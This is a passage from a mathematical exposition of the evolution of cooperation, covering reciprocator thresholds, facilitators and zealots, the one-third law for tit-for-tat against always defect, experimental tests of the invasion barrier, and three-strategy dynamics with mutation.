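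The required share of reciprocators is much larger when encounters are short. With the same b and c, the threshold is 0.67 for two rounds, 0.42 for five and 0.34 for a hundred. If m is no larger than b/(b − c), which is 1.5 here, no share of TFT players is enough.

### When the threshold depends on how common cooperators are

The frequency of cooperators cancelled because switching to defection gains exactly c against everyone in the donation game except reciprocators. In a general Prisoner's Dilemma with many rounds, the cooperator's lead per round is

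z(R − P) − x(T − R) − (1 − z − x)(P − S).

The first term is the buffer effect, which arises because a cooperator earns R against a reciprocator while a defector earns P. The other two terms are what cooperators lose by not defecting against cooperators and against defectors. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, cooperators earn more than defectors if z is above 1/3 when cooperators are very rare, and if z is above 1/2 when they have almost replaced the defectors. For ten rounds with TFT players, the two thresholds are 0.38 and 0.56.

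Between the game's two thresholds, neither cooperators nor defectors take over an infinite population from every starting mixture. At z = 0.4 in the long game, cooperators spread until they make up 20 per cent of the population, where they earn the same as the 40 per cent who defect. If P − S is larger than T − R, cooperators spread only if they are common enough at the start, and otherwise decline.

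The weak-selection inequalities now contain a term for the buffer. Averaging the lead over the mixtures that a takeover passes through, as in the two-strategy case, shows that a single cooperator is more likely to take over than a single defector if

R + S + (2z/(1 − z))(R − P) > T + P.

A single cooperator does better than a neutral mutant if

R + 2S + (3z/(1 − z))(R − P) > T + 2P.

Both return to the impossible conditions at z = 0. For large z the buffer term outweighs everything else.

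| What cooperators achieve in a long game | Share of reciprocators needed if T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 | In the donation game |
|---|---|---|
| earn more than defectors when rare | 0.33 | c/b |
| take over more often than a neutral mutant | 0.40 | c/b |
| take over more often than defectors do | 0.43 | c/b |
| earn more than defectors at every frequency | 0.50 | c/b |

### Mobilia's facilitators

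Mobilia (2012), in *Stochastic dynamics of the prisoner's dilemma with cooperation facilitators*, studied such a buffer in a finite population. Among N players, a fixed number ℓ are "cooperation facilitators", who raise the fitness of cooperators and leave that of defectors unchanged. In the donation game, a cooperator earns b − c from each facilitator and a defector earns nothing, as with reciprocators in a long encounter. Facilitators never reproduce or die, while cooperators and defectors replace one another through pairwise comparison of payoffs.

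A defector earns

v = c − b(ℓ − 1)/(N − 1)

more than a cooperator. The number is ℓ − 1 instead of ℓ because a cooperator has one cooperator fewer among its possible partners than a defector has. This difference is the same for every mixture, so the number of cooperators follows a random walk with a constant bias: its next change is e^v times as likely to be a fall as a rise. A single cooperator therefore takes over from the defectors with probability

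ρ = (e^v − 1)/(e^((N − ℓ)v) − 1).

The outcome depends on whether the density of facilitators, z = ℓ/N, exceeds the cost-to-benefit ratio r = c/b. In a large population with z > r and a small payoff difference, ρ is about b(z − r), which doesn't shrink as N grows. Cooperators are then likely to win from an even start, but defectors still have a chance, unlike in an infinite population. When z < r, ρ falls exponentially with N. Facilitators still raise ρ enormously, but selection opposes cooperators.

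Mobilia ran simulations with 200 players, b = 1 and c = 0.1. The results, averaged over 200,000 runs, agreed closely with the formula, which gives the following probabilities.

| Facilitators | One cooperator takes over | A neutral mutant takes over | Cooperators take over from an even start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (z = 0) | 8 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.0050 | 0.00003 |
| 16 (z = 0.08) | 0.0003 | 0.0054 | 0.09 |
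| 24 (z = 0.12) | 0.017 | 0.0057 | 0.80 |

Adding eight facilitators, enough to cross the threshold of 0.1, makes cooperators likely to win when they were previously unlikely to. Simulations of the Moran process gave the same result. Facilitators also make the contest last longer, because cooperators and defectors earn almost the same when z is close to r, so chance takes longer to eliminate one of them.

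For weak selection, Mobilia states that selection favours cooperators invading and replacing defectors if

b(z − r)(1 − z) > 1/N.

This condition comes from comparing b(z − r) with the neutral value 1/(N(1 − z)). The approximation uses "weak" in a different sense, assuming that v is small but N|v| is large, so that selection has little effect on one replacement but a decisive effect on a whole takeover. When Nδ is much smaller than 1, the condition is stricter than necessary, because the exact value of ρ exceeds the neutral value whenever v is negative, that is, when (ℓ − 1)/(N − 1) > c/b. Fitness in this model is 1 plus the payoff, so lowering b and c together weakens selection. With 200 players, b = 0.1 and c = 0.01, the approximate condition requires 32 facilitators, but the exact formula requires only 21. For large N, the exact requirement is again z > c/b.

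*Evolutionary games with facilitators* (Mobilia, 2013) extended the model to Prisoner's Dilemmas in which the gain from switching varies. Defectors still earn nothing from facilitators, whereas they would earn P from reciprocators in a long game, so the thresholds differ somewhat from those above. Cooperators spread when rare if z exceeds (P − S)/(R + P − S), and they displace the last defectors if z exceeds (T − R)/T.

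One simulated game had 100 players with T = 1, R = 0.2, P = −0.6 and S = −0.8. In an infinite population, cooperators and defectors would coexist when z, the density of facilitators, was between 0.5 and 0.8. In the simulations, a single cooperator did better than a neutral mutant once z passed 0.68. In a second game, with T = 1, R = 0.8, P = 0.6 and S = −0.2, the outcome in an infinite population would depend on the starting mixture for z between 0.2 and 0.5, and the simulated threshold for a single cooperator was about 0.44. The weak-selection average, adjusted for facilitators who give defectors nothing, predicts thresholds of 0.67 and 0.43. In both games the threshold barely changed as the product of population size and selection strength increased from 0.01 to 1,000.

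### Committed players whom others can copy

A facilitator changes payoffs, but nobody imitates it. Later models often use "zealots", who cooperate with everybody and never change their behaviour, but can be imitated. Zealots help defectors too, so cooperators still earn less than defectors. Cooperators benefit because a player looking for someone to copy finds more of them.

Masuda (2012), in *Evolution of cooperation driven by zealots*, studied an infinite population with y zealots per ordinary player. Fitness is 1 − w + w times the payoff, where w measures the strength of selection, and the game has R = 1 and S = P = 0, a borderline Prisoner's Dilemma. All ordinary players end up cooperating if

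T ≤ 1 + y/w.

With one zealot for every ten ordinary players, this allows T up to 1.1 at w = 1 and up to 2 at w = 0.1. Weak selection raises the limit because players who give little weight to payoffs copy zealots even though zealots earn little. The facilitator threshold z > c/b, by contrast, does not depend on the strength of selection.

In a finite population, even one zealot makes full cooperation certain eventually, because at some point all the ordinary players will happen to copy cooperators, and the zealot never stops cooperating. Nakajima and Masuda (2013), in *Evolutionary dynamics in finite populations with zealots*, therefore calculated how long this takes. The time grows roughly as N ln N if T is below 1 + y/w. If T is above that threshold, the time grows exponentially with N, so the eventual certainty has little practical importance.

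The effect of zealots depends more on how players imitate one another than the effect of facilitators does. Cardillo and Masuda (2019), in *Critical mass effect in evolutionary games triggered by zealots*, had players compare payoffs in pairs. In a well-mixed population of 10,000 under fairly strong selection, turning up to half of the players into zealots had little effect on the others in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Under weaker selection, cooperation was higher, but it rose gradually with the share of zealots and did not suddenly take over at a critical share. There was a critical share, about 0.3, when reproduction depended on fitness as in the replicator equation.

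Booker, Miranda and colleagues (2023), in *Discriminatory or Samaritan*, compared both kinds of committed player in one model of humans and AI agents playing the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. "Samaritan" agents cooperate with everyone. "Discriminatory" agents recognise what their partner is about to do and cooperate only with cooperators, which gives cooperators the same payoff lead over defectors as a fixed share of reciprocators does in a long game.

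With 100 humans, Samaritans produced more cooperation when selection was weak, and discriminating agents produced more when it was strong. The formulas of Booker and colleagues explain this difference. A single Samaritan multiplies the ratio of the cooperators' fixation probability to the defectors' by 100, whatever the payoffs, because humans can copy it. Discriminating agents mirror each human's current behaviour, so they offer nothing new to imitate and act only through payoffs, which matter more as selection becomes stronger. In this model, however, the strength of selection doesn't affect whether discriminating agents favour cooperators over defectors.

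*Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (2026) reports a similar advantage for discriminating agents in the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. It took fewer discriminating agents than unconditionally fair ones to sustain fair behaviour, particularly under strong selection.

### Why the share of reciprocators cannot be taken for granted

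Holding z fixed leaves out the hardest part of the problem, which is to explain why there are enough reciprocators when selection acts on them too. Masuda concedes that zealots would not evolve in the game as it stands, and suggests that they may be people who care about something other than material payoffs. A fixed share is also reasonable for agents that someone has programmed, as in the model with AI agents, but not for ordinary players who copy successful strategies.

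In the ten-round example with 40 per cent TFT players and equal shares of the other two types, TFT players earn 13.7 on average, against 11 for cooperators and 10.2 for defectors, so the TFT share would grow if it were not fixed. But a few TFT players in a population of defectors earn less than the defectors and tend to disappear before they can protect anyone.

Even a large share of reciprocators can drift below c/b, because reciprocators and unconditional cooperators earn the same once no defectors are left. Defectors can then spread again. *The evolution of cooperation and diversity by integrated indirect reciprocity* (2023) finds the same tie in a model without repeated encounters, where players decide whom to help based on how people have behaved towards others. Sigmund and Brandt, in *Der Gute, der Böse und der Diskriminator*, likewise conclude that unconditional cooperators can invade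 a population of discriminating players, but defectors can't.

The calculation also applies when z varies. In the replicator equation for a long donation game, the ratio of cooperators to defectors grows at the rate δ(bz − c) at each moment. Cooperators therefore gain on defectors over a period exactly when the average of z over that period is above c/b.

The threshold therefore reappears in models where all three shares evolve. In *Duality between cooperation and defection in the presence of tit-for-tat*, Baek, Yi and Jeong (2017) model an infinite population of ALLC, ALLD and TFT players who make errors with a small probability e. The only mixture in which all three can stay in balance has a TFT share of c/(b(1 − 2e)), which approaches c/b as errors become rare. At that share, cooperators and defectors earn the same, so neither increases relative to the other.

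In a finite population under weak selection, the presence of reciprocators depends less on their payoffs. Some are nearly always there to protect cooperators if mutation is frequent, but if it is rare, cooperators and defectors usually compete without them.

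## Tit-for-tat against always defect

When mutation is rare, a TFT player that appears among defectors is usually alone and earns less than they do. Nowak and colleagues found that, in a finite population under weak selection, it can still be more likely than a neutral mutant to take over.

### The invasion barrier

Let TFT be strategy 1 and ALLD strategy 2. The payoffs for an encounter of m rounds are as follows, with the values for m = 10, R = 3, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1 in brackets.

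| | against TFT | against ALLD |
|---|---|---|
| TFT earns | a_11 = mR (30) | a_12 = S + (m − 1)P (9) |
| ALLD earns | a_21 = T + (m − 1)P (14) | a_22 = mP (10) |

If a share x of a large population plays TFT, a TFT player earns

x(m(R − P) − (T − P)) − (1 − x)(P − S)

more than a defector. The first term is its gain from meeting other TFT players, and the second is its loss from cooperating once with each defector. When m exceeds (T − P)/(R − P), the gain is positive, so each strategy is the best reply to itself. The two terms balance at

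x* = (a_22 − a_12)/(a_11 − a_12 − a_21 + a_22) = (P − S)/(m(R − P) − (T − P) + (P − S)).

In an infinite population, TFT players take over if their initial share is above the invasion barrier x* and die out if it is below. With the payoffs above, x* = 1/(2m − 3) for encounters of m rounds, which is 1/3 for three rounds, 1/5 for four and 1/17 for ten. Longer encounters lower the barrier because TFT players gain from every additional round with each other but lose to a defector only in the first round.

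Because P is greater than S, the barrier stays above zero however long the encounters last. ALLD is therefore an evolutionarily stable strategy in the traditional sense, meaning that a small share of TFT players can't spread in an infinite population made up almost entirely of defectors. In a finite population, chance can carry TFT players over the barrier. With 100 players and ten rounds, they earn more than defectors once there are eight of them. A share of 1/17 would suggest six, but players don't meet themselves. Without selection, the descendants of a single TFT mutant reach eight with probability 1/8.

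### The chance of taking over

Let F_i and G_i be the average payoffs of a TFT player and a defector when there are i TFT players. The number of TFT players in the Moran process changes by at most one per step, and for such processes there is an exact formula for the probability ρ_TFT that a single TFT player takes over:

1/ρ_TFT = 1 + Σ_k Π_i (1 + δG_i)/(1 + δF_i),

where k runs from 1 to N − 1 and i from 1 to k. At δ = 0 each product equals 1, so the right-hand side is N and the probability is 1/N. For small δ each factor is about 1 − δ(F_i − G_i). The payoff lead F_i − G_i appears in every product with k at or above i, and there are N − i of these, so

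1/ρ_TFT ≈ N − δ Σ_i (N − i)(F_i − G_i).

Weak selection raises the probability of a TFT takeover above 1/N if the weighted average of TFT's payoff lead is positive. The weight falls from N − 1 when there is one TFT player to 1 when there is one defector left, so a disadvantage at the start counts for more than an equal advantage at the end.

Substituting the payoffs and adding up gives the condition

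a_11(N − 2) + a_12(2N − 1) > a_21(N + 1) + a_22(2N − 4),

which unconditional cooperators could never meet. For large N it becomes

a_11 + 2a_12 > a_21 + 2a_22.

TFT's payoff advantage over always defect when the opponent plays TFT, a_11 − a_21, must be more than twice its disadvantage when the opponent always defects, a_22 − a_12. This condition is equivalent to x* < 1/3 and is called the one-third law.

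In the ten-round game the gain is 16 and the loss is 1, so TFT easily meets the condition. With N = 1,000 and Nδ = 0.06, one TFT player among defectors takes over with probability 0.00114, and one defector among TFT players with probability 0.00073, compared with 0.001 for a neutral mutant. These figures assume that δ is small for the given N. At a fixed δ, the lone TFT player loses its advantage once the population is large enough.

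### Why one third

The derivation produces the number without making it intuitive. Ohtsuki, Bordalo and Nowak (2007), in *The One-Third Law of Evolutionary Dynamics*, explained it by counting whom players meet during an invasion attempt, which starts with one mutant and ends when its descendants have either died out or taken over. For most of this time there are very few invaders, and in most steps one resident replaces another. Payoff differences between the strategies have no effect in such steps, so Ohtsuki and colleagues counted only the steps that change the number of invaders. In a neutral population, an average attempt includes

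2(N − j)/N

such steps from the state with j invaders.

The average number of changes from the state with j invaders is the probability that the mutant's descendants reach j, multiplied by the average number of changes from that state if they do. The probability is 1/j, and the number of changes is 2j(N − j)/N, counting those after the population returns to the state. In a population of 100, one invasion attempt in 50 reaches 50 invaders, and the population then changes from that state 50 times on average. Averaged over all attempts, there is one change from the state with 50 invaders, compared with almost two from the state with one invader and 0.02 from the state with 99.

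The weights are proportional to N − j, as in the expansion above. In a large population, a share x of invaders therefore has weight 2(1 − x), and the average share is

∫ 2x(1 − x) dx = 1/3,

with x running from 0 to 1. Over a whole attempt, invaders and residents alike meet two residents for every invader. An invader's average payoff is then (a_11 + 2a_12)/3 and a resident's is (a_21 + 2a_22)/3, and the law says that selection favours the invader's takeover if the first is larger. Ohtsuki and colleagues show that the same comparison, with exact counts of encounters, reproduces the condition for any N. As in the general condition for many strategies, weak selection makes it possible to average over a neutral population.

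*Two timescales in stochastic evolutionary games* (2024) gives another explanation of the 1/3, as the probability that two particular lines of descent out of three are the first to meet. The three lines are those of an invader, the resident with which it competes for a place, and the invader's opponent in the game. Traced back in time, they form three pairs, each equally likely to meet first. The opponent owes its strategy to the same mutant as the invader if their two lines meet before either joins the resident's.

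The law covers many processes because its explanation requires few assumptions. Wu and colleagues credit Lessard and Ladret with a proof for every process whose ancestry follows Kingman's coalescent, the standard model in which lines of descent merge two at a time. *Finite populations with frequency-dependent selection* (2012) states the law for any small starting share of invaders, not just a single mutant. To first order, selection changes the invader's chance of taking over in proportion to its payoff lead at x = 1/3.

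The law requires a constant population size and encounters between two players. *Effects of population growth on the success of invading mutants* (2016) found in simulations of growing populations that stronger selection could help a mutant even when the barrier was one third or more. Games with more than two players still have a condition for beating a neutral mutant, but *Evolutionary Multiplayer Games* (2014) points out that it no longer depends explicitly on where the barrier lies. *Fixation probabilities for multi-allele Moran dynamics with weak selection* (Braga, Wardil and Martinez-Garcia, 2026) extends the expansion around neutrality to populations in which more than two types compete at once.

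Comparing TFT's fixation probability with ALLD's, instead of with 1/N, gives all mixtures equal weight and so replaces one third by one half. For large N, Antal, Nowak and Traulsen write

ρ_TFT = 1/N + ω(1/3 − x*),

where ω is a small positive number. A defector invading a TFT population faces a barrier of 1 − x*, so its fixation probability is 1/N + ω(x* − 2/3). TFT has the larger of the two when x* < 1/2. If x* lies between 1/3 and 2/3, both are below 1/N, and selection protects whichever strategy is already common.

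### How many rounds and how many players

With the payoffs of the m-round game, the condition for any population size becomes

m(R − P)(N − 2) > T(N + 1) − S(2N − 1) + P(N − 2).

For R = 3, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1, this requires m > (6N + 3)/(2(N − 2)).

| Population size N | Rounds must exceed |
|---|---|
| 3 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 6.75 |
| 5 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 3.9 |
| 100 | 3.1 |
| very large | 3 |

In a population of two, no number of rounds is enough for selection to favour TFT. Its only opponent is also its only competitor, and TFT never recovers what it loses to a defector in the first round. Other small populations are also difficult for TFT, because a defector it helps is a sizeable part of the competition.

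One can also fix the number of rounds and solve for the population size. The minimum is

N_min = (2a_11 + a_12 + a_21 − 4a_22)/(a_11 + 2a_12 − a_21 − 2a_22),

provided that the denominator is positive. For ten rounds this is 43/14, or about 3.1. Four players are therefore enough, and three only just fail, in line with the 10.5 rounds that they would need.

Such cases led Nowak and colleagues to propose a definition of evolutionary stability for finite populations. A resident strategy is stable in a population of N if a single mutant has a lower fitness than the residents and takes over with a probability below 1/N. The first requirement resembles the traditional definition, which concerns only whether a mutant does worse while it is rare. The second depends on how the mutant does at every stage of a takeover.

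In the ten-round game, ALLD always meets the first requirement against TFT but fails the second when N ≥ 4. TFT meets both against ALLD when N ≥ 3. Each strategy is therefore stable against the other with three players, but only TFT is stable with four or more. TFT is not fully stable, because that requires meeting both requirements against every rival, and ALLC earns exactly as much as TFT in a TFT population.

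In small populations, a strategy can be stable in the traditional sense but not by the new definition, or the reverse. Nowak and colleagues give an example of two strategies, A and B, that are both stable in the traditional sense. By the new definition, only B is stable with up to 12 players, both are stable with 13 to 52, and only A is stable with 53 or more. In a second example, B dominates A, yet A is the only strategy stable by the new definition with up to 17 players. For large populations and weak selection, traditional stability is necessary but not sufficient for stability by the new definition.

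Traditional stability can give little protection against invasion. Suppose that mutants earn an enormous payoff from one another, while residents earn nothing from mutants. Once there are two mutants, they are almost certain to take over. If δ is small, the first mutant is about as likely to reproduce as to die first, so mutants take over with a probability of nearly one half, however large the population.

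### What the benefit has to be

In the donation game, the contest between TFT and ALLD has a simple structure. A TFT player pays c in the first round regardless of its partner. In each of the other m − 1 rounds it earns b − c if the partner also plays TFT and nothing otherwise. A defector benefits from a TFT partner's first move, but so does a TFT player. TFT's lead is therefore

x(m − 1)(b − c) − c,

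and the barrier is x* = c/((m − 1)(b − c)).

Requiring x* to be below 1, 1/2 or 1/3 gives three thresholds for b/c. Substituting m = 1/(1 − q) puts them in the form that *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) lists.

| What TFT achieves | Barrier | m rounds | Continuation probability q | m = 2 | m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| resists invasion by ALLD | x* < 1 | b/c > m/(m − 1) | b/c > 1/q | 2 | 1.11 |
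| takes over more often than ALLD does | x* < 1/2 | b/c > (m + 1)/(m − 1) | b/c > (2 − q)/q | 3 | 1.22 |
| takes over more often than a neutral mutant | x* < 1/3 | b/c > (m + 2)/(m − 1) | b/c > (3 − 2q)/q | 4 | 1.33 |

The thresholds differ because TFT's payoff advantage over always defect depends on how many of its partners also play TFT. When a rare defector appears in a TFT population, practically all of them do, and the gain from the later rounds, (m − 1)(b − c), must exceed c. Averaged over takeovers in both directions, half of the partners play TFT, and the gain must exceed 2c. Averaged over an invasion by a single TFT player, the share is one third, and the gain must exceed 3c. The three thresholds coincide when the advantage is the same in every mixture, as it is for cooperators beside a fixed share of reciprocators. Nowak finds that they also coincide in his models of cooperation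 between relatives.

Reciprocity needs at least the first condition. Nowak argues that if TFT can't withstand ALLD even when TFT is common, no cooperative strategy can. But this condition doesn't show how TFT might become common. The second is also the condition for TFT to be more abundant than ALLD when only these two strategies compete. The third is the strictest, because it requires TFT to do well starting from a single player, when it is weakest.

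All three conditions approach b/c > 1 as encounters become longer. With b = 3 and c = 1, they require more than 1.5, 2 and 2.5 rounds. In a general Prisoner's Dilemma, the number of rounds m must exceed (T − P)/(R − P), (T − S)/(R − P) and (T + P − 2S)/(R − P) respectively. With the standard payoffs, these thresholds are 2, 2.5 and 3 rounds. Taylor and Nowak write the first condition as q > (T − R)/(T − P). It doesn't depend on the loss P − S, because a TFT player surrounded by other TFT players hardly ever meets a defector. In the other two conditions, a lower S raises the number of rounds required.

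### The barrier in laboratory games

The barrier x* also applies to a single player's choice of strategy. If you think your partner plays TFT with probability x and ALLD otherwise, TFT is the better choice when x is above x*. When the barrier is high, cooperating is therefore worthwhile only if you are confident of meeting another reciprocator. Experimental economists call x* the size of the basin of attraction of always defect, because ALLD wins from that share of starting mixtures.

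Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, tested whether this number predicts what people do. They pooled 157,170 choices by 2,415 people from 15 papers, covering 32 combinations of payoffs and continuation probability, a few of which were one-shot games. Each person played a series of repeated games with different partners, and after each round the game continued with a known probability.

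Dal Bó and Fréchette calculated x* for Grim, a strategy that cooperates until the partner defects and then always defects. Against itself and against ALLD, Grim earns the same as TFT, so x* is the same for both strategies. They set x* to 1 where defecting is the better choice even against a partner who is certain to play Grim. The following table gives the percentage of people who cooperated in the first round.

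| | x* above 1/2 | x* at most 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| first repeated game | 36 | 54 |
| seventh | 16 | 56 |
| fifteenth | 20 | 63 |

The difference more than doubled as people gained experience, mostly because they stopped cooperating where the barrier was high. When x* was between 1/2 and 1, cooperation was about as low as in one-shot games, even though cooperation could have been stable, since two Grim players would have had no reason to deviate.

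When the barrier x* was below one half, a barrier 0.1 lower went with about 11 percentage points more cooperation by the fifteenth game. Above one half, the estimated effect was smaller and not statistically distinguishable from zero, although the difference between the two slopes was uncertain (p = 0.10).

Three of the combinations had the same continuation probability, 0.875, and differed only in their payoffs. In the first round of the seventh game, 86 per cent of people cooperated where x* was 0.05, but only about a third did where it was 0.29 and 0.35. The survey can't establish that x* is the best predictor, because x* had a correlation of −0.92 across the data with a related measure, the amount by which the continuation probability exceeds the value at which x* would be 1/2.

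Two further findings make the comparison with TFT and ALLD more plausible. ALLD, TFT and Grim together accounted for more than half of the strategies people used in 15 of 17 sets of results. People whose previous partner had cooperated in the first round were also 12 percentage points more likely to start the next game by cooperating, as one would expect if they were learning how common reciprocators were and comparing that share with the barrier.

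The experiments support the role of x*, but they are not evidence for weak selection. x* depends only on the payoffs and the length of the game, and it separates the same two outcomes whether strategies follow the replicator equation or a person is reasoning about an unknown partner. Under weak selection, payoffs would have barely affected behaviour and cooperation would have been similar in all the experiments, but in the seventh game it ranged from 5 per cent or less to 87 per cent. The one-third law also remains untested, because the survey tested for a change in behaviour at x* = 1/2 and measured nothing equivalent to a lone mutant's chance of taking over.

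In a newer experiment, *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*, Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues (2024) tested the barrier as a prediction made in advance. They varied the temptation to defect and had people play in groups of two or four, where the group succeeded only if everyone cooperated. Larger groups raise the barrier if people judge each partner separately. Suppose that cooperating is the better choice only if the probability that all the others cooperate is at least 0.2. A single partner then has to cooperate with probability 0.2, but three independent partners each have to cooperate with probability 0.58.

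Continuing cooperation followed this prediction. It fell sharply when only the group size increased, and didn't change significantly when a lower temptation offset the larger group. When the group size changed halfway through a session, cooperation gradually moved to the level usual for the new size. But the barrier predicted first moves poorly in these games, unlike in the two-player data.

In another version, only two of the four players had to cooperate. This made success easier than in a pair where both had to, but left open which players would cooperate. Players cooperated less than they did in pairs, as the theory had predicted.

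Boczoń and colleagues also let people exchange messages before playing. This raised the share who started by cooperating from under one per cent to 95 per cent, and continuing cooperation reached 80 per cent. The payoffs, and therefore the barrier, were the same, but people no longer had to guess whether their partners would cooperate.

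## Always cooperate, always defect and tit-for-tat together

When ALLC is added, defectors can exploit its players in every round, but TFT players can give cooperators an advantage over defectors. Antal and colleagues worked out which strategies benefit in a donation game of m rounds. The payoffs are as follows, with the values for m = 10, b = 6 and c = 1 in brackets.

| | against ALLC | against ALLD | against TFT |
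|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC earns | m(b − c) (50) | −cm (−10) | m(b − c) (50) |
| ALLD earns | bm (60) | 0 (0) | b (6) |
| TFT earns | m(b − c) (50) | −c (−1) | m(b − c) (50) |

Against a defector, a TFT player pays c once and an ALLC player pays it in all m rounds.

### Rare mutation: cooperators without a buffer

When mutation is rare, the sign of L_k determines whether selection favours strategy k. To find L_k, add up the scores a_kk + a_ki − a_ik − a_ii against the two rivals and divide by three. The scores are

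ALLC against ALLD: m(b − c) − cm − bm − 0 = −2cm

ALLC against TFT: 0, because all four payoffs are m(b − c)

TFT against ALLD: m(b − c) − c − b − 0 = b(m − 1) − c(m + 1).

Each score changes sign when the two strategies swap places, so

L_ALLC = −2cm/3

L_ALLD = (c(3m + 1) − b(m − 1))/3

L_TFT = (b(m − 1) − c(m + 1))/3.

In the example these are −6.67, −7.67 and 14.33.

The benefit b does not appear in L_ALLC, so selection never favours ALLC when mutation is rare, however large b is. Only two strategies are present during a takeover. When ALLC competes with ALLD, there are no TFT players to help the cooperators and refuse the defectors, so ALLC loses. When ALLC competes with TFT, there are no defectors and the two earn the same, so this contest does not offset ALLC's loss to ALLD.

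A larger b helps TFT take over from ALLD. This barely changes the abundance of ALLC, even though a population of TFT players can drift to ALLC, because under weak selection a lone ALLC player has a chance of about 1/N of taking over either a TFT or an ALLD population. A larger b therefore moves abundance from ALLD to TFT. ALLC becomes more abundant than ALLD above b/c = (5m + 1)/(m − 1), but only because the abundance of ALLD has fallen.

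ALLC also makes it harder for TFT to succeed. In a ten-round game between only TFT and ALLD, TFT is more abundant when b/c exceeds 1.22. With ALLC added, b/c has to exceed 2.33, because ALLD also gains by taking over ALLC populations. In very long games, adding ALLC raises the requirement from b > c to b > 2c.

### Frequent mutation: a buffer of one third

When mutation is frequent, all three strategies stay close to a share of one third, and whether selection favours a strategy depends on the row averages of the payoff table.

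| | Average payoff | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| ALLC | (2bm − 3cm)/3 | 30 |
| ALLD | b(m + 1)/3 | 22 |
| TFT | (2bm − 2cm − c)/3 | 33 |
| whole table | (b − c)(5m + 1)/9 | 28.3 |

Subtracting the average of the whole table from each row gives

H_ALLC = (b(m − 1) − c(4m − 1))/9

H_ALLD = (c(5m + 1) − 2b(m − 1))/9

H_TFT = (b(m − 1) − c(m + 2))/9,

or 1.67, −6.33 and 4.67 in the example. Selection now favours ALLC, provided that

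b/c > (4m − 1)/(m − 1).

Frequent mutation keeps a third of the population playing TFT, whatever TFT earns. ALLC's payoff minus ALLD's is therefore the same as with a fixed share z of TFT players, b(m − 1)z − cm, with z = 1/3. This gives b(m − 1)/3 − cm, so ALLC overtakes ALLD at b/c = 3m/(m − 1).

ALLC needs a larger benefit to be favoured than to earn more than ALLD, because it must also make up for earning less than TFT. One partner in three is a defector, whom an ALLC player helps in m − 1 more rounds than a TFT player does, so ALLC earns c(m − 1)/3 less than TFT. ALLC's payoff is above the average only if its lead over ALLD is larger than this shortfall, which raises the benefit-to-cost threshold from 3m/(m − 1) to (4m − 1)/(m − 1).

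Antal and colleagues list the following thresholds for b/c. The columns headed "long" give their limits for very long games.

| What happens above the threshold | Rare mutation | m = 10 | long | Frequent mutation | m = 10 | long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| selection favours TFT | (m + 1)/(m − 1) | 1.22 | 1 | (m + 2)/(m − 1) | 1.33 | 1 |
| TFT is more abundant than ALLD | (2m + 1)/(m − 1) | 2.33 | 2 | (2m + 1)/(m − 1) | 2.33 | 2 |
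| selection opposes ALLD | (3m + 1)/(m − 1) | 3.44 | 3 | (5m + 1)/(2(m − 1)) | 2.83 | 2.5 |
| ALLC is more abundant than ALLD | (5m + 1)/(m − 1) | 5.67 | 5 | 3m/(m − 1) | 3.33 | 3 |
| selection favours ALLC | never | – | – | (4m − 1)/(m − 1) | 4.33 | 4 |

Mutation affects TFT very little in this table. The threshold at which TFT overtakes ALLD is the same at every mutation rate, and TFT is always more abundant than ALLC. Mutation has a much larger effect on ALLC, which needs other strategies to be present at the same time.

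### How much mutation cooperators need

Between the two extremes, selection favours ALLC if L_ALLC + μH_ALLC is positive. When b/c is above (4m − 1)/(m − 1), this means

μ > 6cm/(b(m − 1) − c(4m − 1)).

In the example, the threshold is 60/15 = 4. If one newcomer in a hundred picks a random strategy, selection favours ALLC in populations of more than 400 players and opposes it in smaller ones.

The same condition, solved for the benefit, is

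b/c > (4m − 1)/(m − 1) + 6m/((m − 1)μ).

For ten rounds, b/c must exceed 5 at μ = 10, 11 at μ = 1 and 71 at μ = 0.1. So the statement that no benefit is large enough holds only in the limit of rare mutation. At any positive μ some benefit is large enough, but the required benefit soon becomes implausibly large as μ falls.

These conditions give the direction of selection's effect but not its size, which is small for ALLC. With Nδ = 0.01, the abundances in the example are as follows.

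| μ | ALLC | ALLD | TFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 0.3222 | 0.3206 | 0.3572 |
| 1 | 0.3306 | 0.3256 | 0.3439 |
| 4 | 0.3333 | 0.3297 | 0.3370 |
| 10 | 0.3336 | 0.3315 | 0.3349 |

ALLC is most abundant at a μ of about 9.5, where it exceeds one third by only about 1/44 of the amount it falls below one third when mutation is rare. Mutation frequent enough to buffer cooperators also removes most of selection's influence on abundance, so much of ALLC's improvement is a reduction in its loss.

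### Cooperators and cooperation

Selection can promote cooperation without favouring ALLC, since TFT players also cooperate with one another. It raises the combined share of ALLC and TFT above the neutral two thirds exactly when it pushes ALLD below one third. With rare mutation this requires

b/c > (3m + 1)/(m − 1).

TFT then has to beat ALLD by more than ALLD beats ALLC, which in the table of scores means that b(m − 1) − c(m + 1) has to exceed 2cm.

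With ten rounds, selection favours TFT once b/c exceeds 1.22, but it favours the two cooperative strategies together, TFT and ALLC, only once b/c exceeds 3.44. When b = 3, c = 1, Nδ = 0.01 and mutation is rare, the abundances are 0.342 for TFT, 0.336 for ALLD and 0.322 for ALLC. TFT is the most common strategy, but TFT and ALLC together have an abundance of 0.664, slightly below the two-thirds expected without selection, because ALLC loses more than TFT gains. Since the population nearly always consists of one strategy, 0.664 is also the proportion of moves that are cooperative.

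With b = 6 the combined share is 0.679, so selection now promotes cooperation, although ALLC is just as rare as with b = 3. The two questions can therefore have opposite answers in the same population.

More frequent mutation makes both conditions easier to meet. With b = 3, selection favours ALLD when μ is below 4 and opposes it when μ is higher. ALLC stays below one third at every mutation rate, because b/c is less than 4.33.

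### Why the population goes round in a cycle

Abundances are long-run averages, and they don't show in what order the strategies replace one another. The replicator equation provides a first clue. In an infinite population without mutation, let z be the share of TFT players and y the share of defectors. The payoffs give

dz/dt = δyz((m − 1)(b − c)z − c).

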